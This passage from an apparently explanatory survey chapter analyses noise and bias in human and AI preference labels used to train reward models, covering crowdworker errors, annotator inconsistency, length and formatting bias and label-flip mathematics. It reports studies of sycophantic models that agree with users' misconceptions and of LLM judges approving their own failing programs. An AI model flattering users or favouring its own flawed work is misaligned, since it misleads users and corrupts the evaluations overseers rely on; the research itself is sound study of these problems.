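| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The styles rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most, even though their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Adding more crowdworkers would not have fixed this, because the team already took the most common answer from several workers, which usually discarded an error that only one of them spotted.

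The researchers' own rates come from 60 responses or fewer per style. At that sample size, 12.5% and 24.6% correspond to about 6 and 14 errors, so the apparent rise in real errors could be chance. The gap of 22 percentage points on authoritative responses is too big for chance to explain. But the researchers knew what they were testing, and independent experts would have been a better standard.

Asking about each quality separately doesn't solve the problem either. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included responses that belonged to a different prompt. Workers rated these lower than the other response more than 97% of the time, so they were reading the responses. But they also marked the misplaced responses as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the prompt. Their bad impression of one quality seems to have affected how they judged the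 others.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It drew wide attention in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it was sycophantic. One suspected cause is that annotators prefer responses that agree with the user.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined which features of a response predict human preferences in Anthropic's helpfulness labels. GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs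 was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always first. Other things being equal, labelers were also more likely to prefer truthful responses.

Preferring the response that agrees with the user is not an error when the user is right, so Sharma and colleagues also built pairs in which the user stated one of 266 misconceptions. One response corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed persuasively. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that an AI model had rated as more plausible.

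The experiment is better evidence about whether people can recognize a false argument than about whether they enjoy agreement, because the workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves. The test was also hard, because a reward model chose each agreeable response as the best of 4,096 attempts. Ordinary training data would rarely contain responses this persuasive, at least until a policy has learned to write them.

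Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguished between warranted and unwarranted agreement with users. They had a language model sort the claims in each prompt into categories such as valid, invalid and contested, and score how far each response agreed with those claims. The same grading method had matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 test examples. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one.

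| Claims in the prompt | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Many pairs were ties. Among the rest, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and just over 52% in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Much of the overall preference for agreement comes from cases where agreement was appropriate, so not all of it is bias.

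The last row is the most troubling for Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own prompts and may hold the mistaken view themselves. Anthropic's workers only acted as users, and their preference for agreement was small on these claims. This difference in roles could plausibly explain the gap between the two datasets, but they also differ in their prompts and models. The margins don't control for length or other features, unlike the regression by Sharma and colleagues.

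The variation between datasets may matter more to a team collecting labels than any average. On the same type of claim, human labelers favored agreement by 23 points in one dataset and slightly disfavored it in another.

### Length and formatting

In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality scores rose with length until responses became repetitive. This could be a bias toward length, or the longer responses could have been more useful. A cleaner test would lengthen a response without adding information.

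Min, Lee and colleagues (*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, 2025) tried to find the individual labels that length or flattery had distorted. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's errors on a test set would change if one training example counted slightly more. To look for length bias, they built a test set in which the better response was always concise, then flagged training pairs that made a reward model worse on this set. The method worked well when they planted length bias by flipping 6.56% of the labels to favor longer responses. They then applied it to Anthropic's original labels, and human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged examples to be mislabeled.

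That number comes from the most suspicious examples, so it doesn't measure the share of bad labels in the whole dataset. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with crowdworkers on about 37% of ordinary comparisons, so a second opinion would dispute many randomly chosen labels too. The two figures come from different procedures, but the excess over a random sample that bias could explain may be fairly small.

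Other evidence also suggests that length has a modest effect. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained a reward model on Anthropic's unaltered labels. The model's scores had a correlation of only 0.16 with response length, so length would account for less than 3% of their variation.

The available evidence on formatting is about disagreement. Zhang and colleagues named formatting as one cause of the disputes they read, so tastes evidently differ. But a sample of disputed pairs can't reveal a preference that everyone shares, because it leaves out the pairs that annotators agree on.

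### Whose preferences the labels represent

Even careful annotators produce biased labels if they differ from the people the product is for. Suppose that group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of annotators and $u_g$ of users, and that its members prefer response B with probability $t_g$. If the target is the average user, the bias is

$$\sum_g (w_g - u_g)\,t_g.$$

Suppose one group prefers B 70% of the time and another prefers it 30% of the time. If users are evenly split between the groups but 90% of annotators belong to the first, the labels will favor B 66% of the time instead of the correct 50%. Hiring more annotators from the same pool does not reduce this 16-point error.

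Recruitment rules can cause this kind of mismatch. Hosking and colleagues accepted only native English speakers with perfect approval records on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Such rules probably reduce careless answers, but they also narrow the range of people whose preferences are collected.

A team can correct the mismatch by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, provided it knows who gave each label. PRISM, a dataset Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, makes this possible. People from many countries talked with language models and scored the replies, and the dataset links those scores to information about each participant. But reweighting makes the result depend heavily on a few people when a group is small, and it can't recover the views of people who never take part in online studies.

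### Annotators who contradict themselves

PRISM also includes exchanges that the same person scored more than once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used these repeat scores to argue, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, that some labels do not express a preference at all. They build on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion only when asked.

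A search of PRISM found 136 pairs, among 683 candidates, in which the prompts were nearly identical but one person's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. This count overstates inconsistency, because people can reasonably give different scores to different responses, and only 65 of the 136 pairs had the same response. In 44 cases, the prompt, response and model were all identical. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello".

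The researchers classified the 44 cases by reading them:

- They called 25 "non-attitudes", meaning that the exchange gave people nothing to have a preference about. The greeting is one of these.
- In 14, they thought people had constructed a preference on the spot. Someone gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.
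- Four looked like confusion or careless reading, such as a high score for a reply that only repeated the prompt.
- They attributed one to a real but unsettled opinion.

The researchers could not observe what anyone was thinking, so these categories depend on what the conversations were about. They classified all 18 generic exchanges as non-attitudes, but that follows almost directly from the assumption that nobody has preferences about greetings. Because they examined only cases with a large gap, the results don't show how often people repeat their scores.

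For the effect of filtering, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. They used language models to sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random set of that person's ratings}}.$$

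The two sets of ratings are the same size. A value near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes. The half of annotators with lower values rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

They then simulated small labeling teams by drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful. According to the paper, filtering out the more inconsistent annotators changed the majority vote on 18.6% of prompts. The cutoff was the median, so the filter removed half of all annotators.

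Some of those verdicts would probably have flipped with a random half of the annotators too, because five people drawn at random often produce a different majority on a close question. The appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half was used and 11 when only the less consistent half was used, but it omits the total needed to relate these counts to the 18.6%. Comparing the filter with random halves would show how much of the change comes from consistency.

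The measure also doesn't test whether people would give the same prompt the same rating twice. Suppose a theme contains five prompts that range from mild to severe. One annotator rates all five at 100, and another rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If the two annotators' ratings vary equally overall, the second gets the higher inconsistency score, even though they may be making finer distinctions. That could explain part of the link between "consistency" and high harm ratings.

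### Noise, bias or unformed opinions

The same paper's results on prompts with nearly the same meaning are more helpful for telling noise from bias. Two prompts asked how to reverse-engineer an app for security research. About 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3. The individual differences canceled out, as we would expect from noise.

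Two other prompts asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. About 24% of annotators rated these more than 30 points apart, and this time the averages also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7. Adding more annotators would not have removed this 15-point gap. If the prompts mean the same thing, the wording biased the ratings. But the higher-rated prompt asks for a rapid increase in reactivity while "ignoring alarms", which a reader might reasonably find more dangerous.

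Unformed opinions could explain both results. A phrase or a passing thought easily sways someone without a settled view. When these influences vary from person to person, they produce noise. But a labeling project usually shows everyone the same instructions and text, so a phrase that sways one annotator may sway many in the same direction.

Whether the permissive annotators in PluriHarms were biased depends on what the labels are meant to measure. The dataset has no outside standard of harm, so the stricter half may have been overrating it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing A over B in 75% of contexts can be a weak preference worth training on, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that demographics, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so a team can't avoid the problem by hiring from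 particular groups.

### When the chosen response is swapped

Wu tested whether annotators would notice if someone changed their answer. Fifty people on Prolific each judged 20 pairs from Anthropic's data. For four of those pairs, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page, presented it as their choice, and asked them to explain the choice. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them never objected.

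One participant had correctly chosen the response that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

Some participants noticed swaps that were not counted as detected, because a swap counted only if the written explanation explicitly said that the wrong response was on the page. Wu reports that 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described them afterwards without having objected to any. The page also hid the other response, so participants had to rely on memory.

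Wu's experiment casts more doubt on the reasons people give for their choices than on the labels themselves. An ordinary labeling project records the first click, which Wu did not alter, so the experiment doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are arbitrary. But if people can readily explain a choice they never made, written reasons like those *HelpSteer2-Preference* relied on are weak evidence of what drove their actual choices.

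### Annotators who use a language model

A crowdworker can paste a pair into a chatbot and submit its answer. The dataset would then record an AI label as a human one. If this happens for a share $s$ of labels, the bias in the supposedly human data becomes

$$(1-s)\,b_{\text{human}} + s\,b_{\text{AI}}.$$

If human bias is 2 points, AI bias is 12 points and 30% of the labels come from chatbots, the total bias is 5 points. Standard quality checks might not catch this and could make it worse. A language model would easily pass a test like the one with misplaced responses. Workers who consulted the same model would also agree with each other more often, so a team that dismisses people for disagreeing with their colleagues might keep the chatbot users and lose honest workers.

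Chatbot use is harder to detect in preference labels than in writing tasks, because a label is a single click and leaves no text to inspect. Wu disabled copying and pasting, which makes chatbots less convenient but doesn't rule them out. A team could also compare each worker's choices with those of several popular models. A worker who matches one model far more often than other workers do is worth investigating, though a high match alone doesn't prove that they used a chatbot.

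### How far human bias cancels or can be reduced

The best argument for the low-bias view is that people have different biases. Suppose each annotator has a personal lean on some kind of pair, with mean $\bar b$ and variance $\tau^2$ across the people a team might hire. With $m$ annotators contributing equally, the leans add an expected squared error of

$$\bar b^{\,2} + \frac{\tau^2}{m}.$$

If personal leans have a standard deviation of 20 points and a mean of zero, the typical error is 10 points with four annotators and 2 points with a hundred. Collecting more labels from the same people does not reduce this error, so ten annotators would leave a typical error of about 6 points even if they labeled a million pairs. Adding annotators does not reduce the shared lean $\bar b$, and the tendency to miss errors in authoritative responses looks like a shared lean.

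Some apparent biases reflect what users actually like. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. If the labels are meant to capture what users like, they should include a preference for warmth or detail. Failing to notice a false statement is still an error, since a user who asks for facts presumably wants true ones.

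Better procedures can reduce some of the bias that annotators share. Hosking and colleagues found that workers who had just checked a response for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. A checklist can therefore change what a label measures, but the researchers paid £0.60 per pair for error checks, compared with £0.30 for overall ratings alone. They also suggest using a selected group of trained annotators, though they did not test one.

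Experts help most when they can check something that other annotators would have to take on trust. On matters of taste, they have no special knowledge of what users want, and they still disagree with each other, as the experts in MultiPref often did.

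## Systematic errors in AI labels

People may respond to a feature just as strongly as a judge does, so finding that the feature predicts the judge's choices doesn't show that the judge's labels are more biased than human ones. The fairest test is to have people and judges label the same pairs, then run the regression from the previous section on each set of labels. Suppose the length coefficient is 0.24 for people, as in the earlier example, and 0.60 for a judge. With other features equal, the judge chooses the longer response 65% of the time, about 9 percentage points more often than people do.

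Many researchers instead build pairs of responses that differ in only one feature, and count any consistent choice as bias. This isolates the feature but doesn't show which response people would prefer. Much of the evidence also comes from GPT-4 and other models from 2023 and 2024, and later judges don't always behave the same way.

### Length

A judge that can't check an answer may rate it by how thorough it looks. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

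To isolate the effect of length, *Judging the Judges* used 50 pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The score in the table below is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer response minus the share on which it chose the shorter. The last column gives the equivalent score for pairs that presented the same content in markdown (headings, bold type and lists) and in plain prose.

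| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Llama and the two Gemini models favored longer responses. The small negative scores for GPT-4o and Claude could be due to chance, since the test used only 50 pairs. In another 25 pairs, the shorter response was a cut-off version of the longer one, and all five judges chose the complete response at least 88% of the time.

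Norman and colleagues found almost no length effect in ordinary data. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges, including several released in early 2026. They contrast this with work from 2023 in which length explained 20–40% of the variance.

These two results conflict less than they seem to. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were in both studies, and they had correlations of only 0.001 and 0.003 on MT-Bench despite strongly preferring the expanded responses. Judges probably decide mostly on content when the responses differ in content, as they do in ordinary pairs, and on length when little else separates them. The near-zero correlations for the 2026 judges therefore don't rule out a preference for padding in close pairs.

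Length can also count against a response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems, each with a right and a wrong answer. Four were more accurate when the right answer was concise. The accuracy of one of these fell from 81% when the right answer was concise to 56% when it was wordy. These were reward models, not judges, but a team that assumes every automatic scorer scores long answers higher could correct in the wrong direction.

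### Length-controlled scoring

AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test in which a judge compares a model's responses with those of a reference model, corrects for length with a regression. In simplified form, the chance that the model wins on prompt $x$ is

$$P(\text{win on } x) = \sigma(\alpha + \lambda L_x + \delta_x).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the model's general advantage over the reference, $L_x$ is the difference in length between the two responses on a standard scale, and $\delta_x$ accounts for prompts that suit one model better than the other. After fitting these terms to the judge's verdicts, one sets $L_x$ to zero and averages the model's predicted chance of winning over all prompts. This average is the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would have won if the responses had been equally long.

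Suppose a model is exactly as good as the reference but always writes longer responses, with $L_x = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. Its raw win rate is 62%, but its length-controlled win rate is 50%. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, the correction brought the automatic rankings closer to those from human votes on Chatbot Arena.

The same idea can correct single labels. If a judge gives the longer response a probability $p$ of being better, the corrected probability is

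$$p' = \sigma\Big(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \lambda L\Big).$$

How much of the length coefficient to subtract depends on what the labels should match. If the judge with a coefficient of 0.60 gives the longer response a probability of 55%, subtracting the full 0.60 from the log-odds lowers this to 40%. But if the labels should match people, whose coefficient is 0.24, one should subtract only the excess of 0.36, which gives 46%. The full correction would also remove the preference for length that people really have.

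The regression also can't separate the effect of length from the effects of anything correlated with it. If longer responses contain more useful information, $\lambda$ absorbs some of that value and the correction penalizes good answers. A variant called AdapAlpaca partly avoids this by comparing each response with a reference of similar length.

### Formatting and other surface cues

Formatting is one of the few areas where people and AI judges have been compared directly. In *Judging the Judges*, two people judged 30 of the markdown pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53%.

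The sample is small, with only thirty pairs and two people. The lowest of the four judges' rates exceeds the human rate by only about five pairs, which could be chance, but the highest exceeds it by about twelve. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the result doesn't show how large the bias is in current models. The result still fits the high-bias half of Lambert's rule, because the judges had a strong and consistent preference that the two people mostly lacked.

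Fake references and rich formatting are other surface cues that can sway both people and language models, according to 2024 work cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). An AI judge trained on human preferences could have learned this weakness from them.

If formatting doesn't matter for the product, a team can convert both responses to plain text before the judge compares them. But if users want lists and headings, the labels should reflect formatting, and this conversion removes it.

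### A judge's own text

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) gives a simple reason why a judge might favor its own responses. A language model assigns high probability to text like its own, and as a judge it may treat probable text as good. But a strong model's responses are often better, so favoring them isn't necessarily bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of stronger models' self-preference matched their better performance.

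Restricting the test to questions that the judge itself got wrong removes the cases where it deserved to win. But those are also questions that the judge finds hard, and a confused judge will choose many wrong answers regardless of who wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They first had the judge compare its own wrong answer with a better answer from another model. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question, and computed

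$$\Delta = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{other model's wrong answer}),$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 65% on average. It gave the other models' wrong answers about 42%, which leaves a self-preference of 23 points.

That was one of the larger amounts of self-preference left after the control. The researchers repeated the setups of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all, and the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no preference for itself or a preference against itself. Most of the judges were models from 2024 or earlier.

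More recent judges can still approve their own mistakes. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models decide whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. For each judge, they calculated

$$\frac{\text{share of failed tests it marked as passed, on its own programs}}{\text{the same share on unrelated models' programs}}.$$

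A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B, whose difference from 1 could be due to chance. GPT-5 still gave the right verdict 97% of the time overall, so its ratio describes how its few errors were distributed.

This could happen without GPT-5 recognizing its own work. A model that misreads a programming problem may write a faulty program and later approve it because of the same misreading. To check whether GPT-5's failures were simply harder to spot, Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs by how accurately all twelve judges assessed them. The ratio stayed above 7 in every group except the easiest. This grouping controls for general difficulty, but not for mistakes that GPT-5 makes both as a programmer and as a judge. Whichever explanation is right, a team collecting labels gets the same errors.

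Self-preference also appeared on a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, where GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points out of 100, compared with a panel of five judges. Among the open models tested on instruction-following, self-preference was clearly stronger when the judge compared two responses, as preference labels require, than when it scored them separately.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model selected 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and all ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points higher than the other selections, but most other judges also gave high scores to the selections of strong selectors. The study adjusted for this and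 for each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections, giving two adjacent scores in at least 81% of their ratings for each quality. The remaining self-preference averaged 0.003 points.

Their design removes differences in wording, which is where a preference for familiar text would arise, so the finding provides little evidence about ordinary responses. The average can also be near zero because judges with opposite biases cancel each other out, and the researchers did find substantial variation between judges.

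A second experiment gave a much clearer result. The researchers told each judge that a selection was either its own or another language model's, whether or not this was true. Selections labeled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 and those labeled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges favored selections labeled as their own. This bias is easy to avoid by never mentioning in a judge's prompt who wrote a response.

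### Preference leakage

Removing a judge's own responses from the data can still leave responses that resemble them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines the case where a judge evaluates a student model trained on data written by a model related to the judge. The student may have picked up features that the judge favors.

The researchers trained copies of the same student model, each on responses from a different model, such as GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each of those models then judged the copies against each other. For each copy, the researchers averaged its win rates under the two judges and calculated how far its win rate under the judge whose responses it was trained on exceeded that average, as a percentage of the average. The preference leakage score is the mean of the two copies' percentages.

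For GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6%. If the two copies were equally good, this would mean that each won about 62% of comparisons under its related judge and 38% under the other. The score fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the data:

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
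| Data-writing model descended from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, closely related version | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

For preference data, the training method matters more. The 23.6% comes from students trained to imitate whole responses. When the two models only labeled pairs of responses and the student learned from those labels through DPO, the score was 5.2%, or win rates of about 53% and 47%. A label conveys only which response won, without the phrasing and layout that a full response also conveys. This result is reassuring for AI labels, but it comes from only one student and one pair of judges.

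The judges were no better than chance at recognizing their students' responses, but a small classifier could tell the three sets of students apart 82% of the time. So the responses had distinctive features that could affect a judge even if it didn't recognize its student. To find out which features mattered, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses while keeping their meaning. Neutralizing the style reduced the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralizing the format reduced it to 9.8%, and changing the wording reduced it to 11.2%.

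Leakage is especially misleading when a team uses the same model to produce training data and to judge the trained model, because the trained model can then score higher by resembling its judge. Testing with people or an unrelated judge avoids this direct link between the training data and the test.

### Wrong answers that the judge cannot detect

Pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer show how often a judge picks the wrong one. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, sampled many answers to each question from the same model and checked them automatically. Both answers in a pair came from one model, so they tended to look alike. The best judge, Claude 3.5, chose the correct answer 86% of the time in mathematics, 63% on difficult science questions and only 54% for code, barely better than guessing.

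Judges have improved a lot since then. The table shows how well five of the judges tested by Norman and colleagues matched the human labels in MT-Bench and the correctness labels in JudgeBench.

| Judge | Released | Matched people, MT-Bench | Chose the correct answer, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 83% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 84% | 81% |
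| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 85% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 85% | 96% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was 29 points more accurate than GPT-4o on checkable answers, but its agreement with people was only 2 points higher. A team that selects its judge by agreement with human labels could easily miss this difference in accuracy. Choosing the newest judge isn't enough either, since GPT-5.4 was the newest in the table and still chose the wrong answer in almost a fifth of cases.

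An AI judge's mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across prompts. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that judges favored their own incorrect answers particularly on tasks where they performed badly. Labels from such a judge are least reliable on the prompts that are hardest for it. On those prompts, running the code in an answer or giving the judge a verified reference answer would help more than asking it to be careful.

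### One judge for many kinds of people

An AI judge can choose the response that most people prefer and still misrepresent how many people prefer it. Suppose 60% of users prefer response A to response B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies a gap of 0.41 between the scores of the two responses. If a judge picks A 95% of the time, its labels imply a gap of 2.9, about seven times as large.

AI judges may often repeat the same error. On the median pair, the small judges in Yagubyan's test gave the same label in nearly every repeated run, while the experts in MultiPref often disagreed with each other. The datasets differ, so the contrast is only suggestive.

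When cultural groups disagree about which response is better, an AI judge's systematic error becomes a cultural bias. The formula for an unrepresentative annotator pool then also applies to the judge, as if nearly all the annotators came from one group. Asking the same judge again doesn't remove this bias, just as hiring more annotators from that group wouldn't.

Researchers can test whether an AI judge matches some groups' preferences better than others' by using a dataset such as PRISM, which records who gave each score. They would calculate the judge's agreement with each group separately and compare it with how well members of that group agree with each other. A single agreement figure for the whole population could be high even if the judge consistently disagreed with a minority. If a judge fails the test, a team could prompt it to answer as a member of a particular group would, but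 they would still need real labels from that group to check the answers.

### What prompts, votes and extra judges can remove

A better prompt helps when the judge has the relevant ability but doesn't use it. In tests by Frick and colleagues, switching Claude 3.5 from one standard judging prompt to another raised its accuracy in mathematics from 63% to 86%. For code, the same switch raised it only from 52% to 54%, presumably because neither prompt enabled the judge to identify which programs worked.

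Prompting did little to reduce AI judges' preference for related models. Li and colleagues took human-labeled pairs in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. They measured how often GPT-4 chose that response when people preferred the other, and subtracted how often it made the opposite mistake. A score of zero would mean that GPT-4's errors favored neither side.

| Method | Lean toward the student, in points |
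|---|---|
| Original judge | 17.8 |
| Prompt against the bias | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrased responses | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Calibration on a held-out set | 7.3 |

The only large improvement came from measuring the judge's bias on separate examples and adjusting its scores. Results for reasoning are also mixed in other studies. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, reasoning helped some judges and made Qwen models worse.

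Repeated votes from one judge can strengthen a preference for markdown, just as they can for position. Additional judges help if their biases differ. If a team assigned each pair at random to one of the five judges in the first table of this section, the average lean toward longer responses would be 0.18, well below the leans of the three judges that favored length. The average lean toward markdown would be 0.53, because four of the five strongly preferred it. Those four came from Google, Anthropic and Meta, so using different developers would not have helped much.

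More generally, if the errors of $K$ judges are equally large and have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, averaging the judges is worth

$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and even a hundred are worth fewer than two.

Several results suggest that judges from different developers share some errors. All ten judges that Chae and colleagues tested, from nine developers, gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* points out that even judges from a separate model family may favor the models under test, because their training data overlap. In the leakage experiments, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had scores close to zero when paired with each other, but high scores when paired with Gemini. This may be because GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences. The leakage score compares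 two judges with each other, so it can't detect a preference they share.

Self-preference should be easier to reduce by combining judges, because each judge favors a different model. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced but did not eliminate it. Including accurate judges mattered more than drawing them from many families. Dropping the criteria on which judges disagreed also reduced self-preference, but this keeps any error that all the judges make.

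Comparing AI judges only with each other can't reveal an error they all share. To find one, a team needs verified answers or human labels, which it can also use to correct the AI labels statistically.

### Where judges are less biased than people

AI judges have their clearest advantage over human labelers on factual accuracy. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers missed most of the errors that the researchers found in authoritative-sounding responses. The best two judges on JudgeBench picked the correct answer 96% of the time. If the labels should reflect factual accuracy, a judge that accurate would probably be less biased than those crowdworkers. The comparison is indirect because the crowdworkers were not tested on JudgeBench's questions.

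AI judges have also improved at evaluating code. In 2024, the best judge was barely better than chance at choosing the working program. In the later tests by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted whether a program would pass a given test at least 95% of the time. Predicting a single test result is a different task from choosing between two programs, and accuracy on it depends on how many programs pass. Still, few crowdworkers could predict the result without running the code. The AI judge's advantage is weakest when it wrote one of the programs, so a team should use a different model to label them.

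Judges may also do better than people on long answers. A person paid by the pair loses money by reading slowly, and may judge a 2,000-word answer by its opening and layout. A language model processes the whole text every time, but may still miss a mistake near the end. Researchers could compare the two by planting the same error at different points in a long answer and recording how often people and judges prefer the flawed answer to a correct one.

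When a program can verify the result, as with most code and some mathematics, a team needs neither human nor AI labelers to judge correctness. The AI judge's advantage over crowdworkers is most useful for factual claims in open-ended answers, which no simple program can check. To confirm that advantage, experts would have to check the claims in the same responses that the crowdworkers and the judge labeled.

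## What noise and bias do to a reward model

A reward model averages over many labels, so in theory noise only lowers the confidence of its rankings, while bias makes some of them wrong. Experiments mostly support this, but they also suggest that random label errors can cause a systematic error in the model.

### Random flips shrink the margins

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and each label then flips with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the two responses contain. The share of labels that favor A becomes

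$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p - \tfrac12)$. As long as fewer than half of the labels flip, the response that people prefer still gets most of the labels, and with enough data a reward model will rank it higher. If exactly half of the labels flip, they contain no information about which response people prefer.

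Flipped labels shrink the gap between two responses' scores. If people prefer A 80% of the time and 20% of labels flip, A wins only 68% of the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap is the log-odds of this share, so it falls from 1.39 to 0.75. Larger gaps shrink even more. With 20% flips, no response can win more than 80% of its labels, so a gap of 4.6 (a 99% preference) falls to 1.35.

The shrunken gaps are also inconsistent with each other. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, which implies that they prefer A to C 94% of the time. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels changes these rates to 68%, 68% and 76%. The first two score gaps now add up to 1.51, but the gap between A and C is only 1.18, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons exactly. The reward model can only approximate them, though it would still put the three responses in the right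 order.

Flips also make each label less informative. For closely matched responses, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ means that reaching the same accuracy takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. A large dataset can make up for 20% flips fairly easily, but few are large enough to make up for 40%.

Randomly flipped labels count as noise if only the ranking of responses matters, but they bias estimates of the exact preference rate toward 50%. If 10% of labels were flipped, a true rate of 60% would look like 58%, however many labels a team collected.

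### Bias changes the rankings

Now suppose that labelers respond to the true scores $s$ plus some multiple $\lambda$ of a feature $f$ that should not matter, such as length:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big((s_1 - s_2) + \lambda(f_1 - f_2)\big).$$

The reward model's loss is lowest when its scores equal $s + \lambda f$, apart from a constant for each prompt. More labels bring the scores closer to this sum. We cannot tell from the labels alone how much of a score comes from quality and how much from length, because every label depends on both in the same way.

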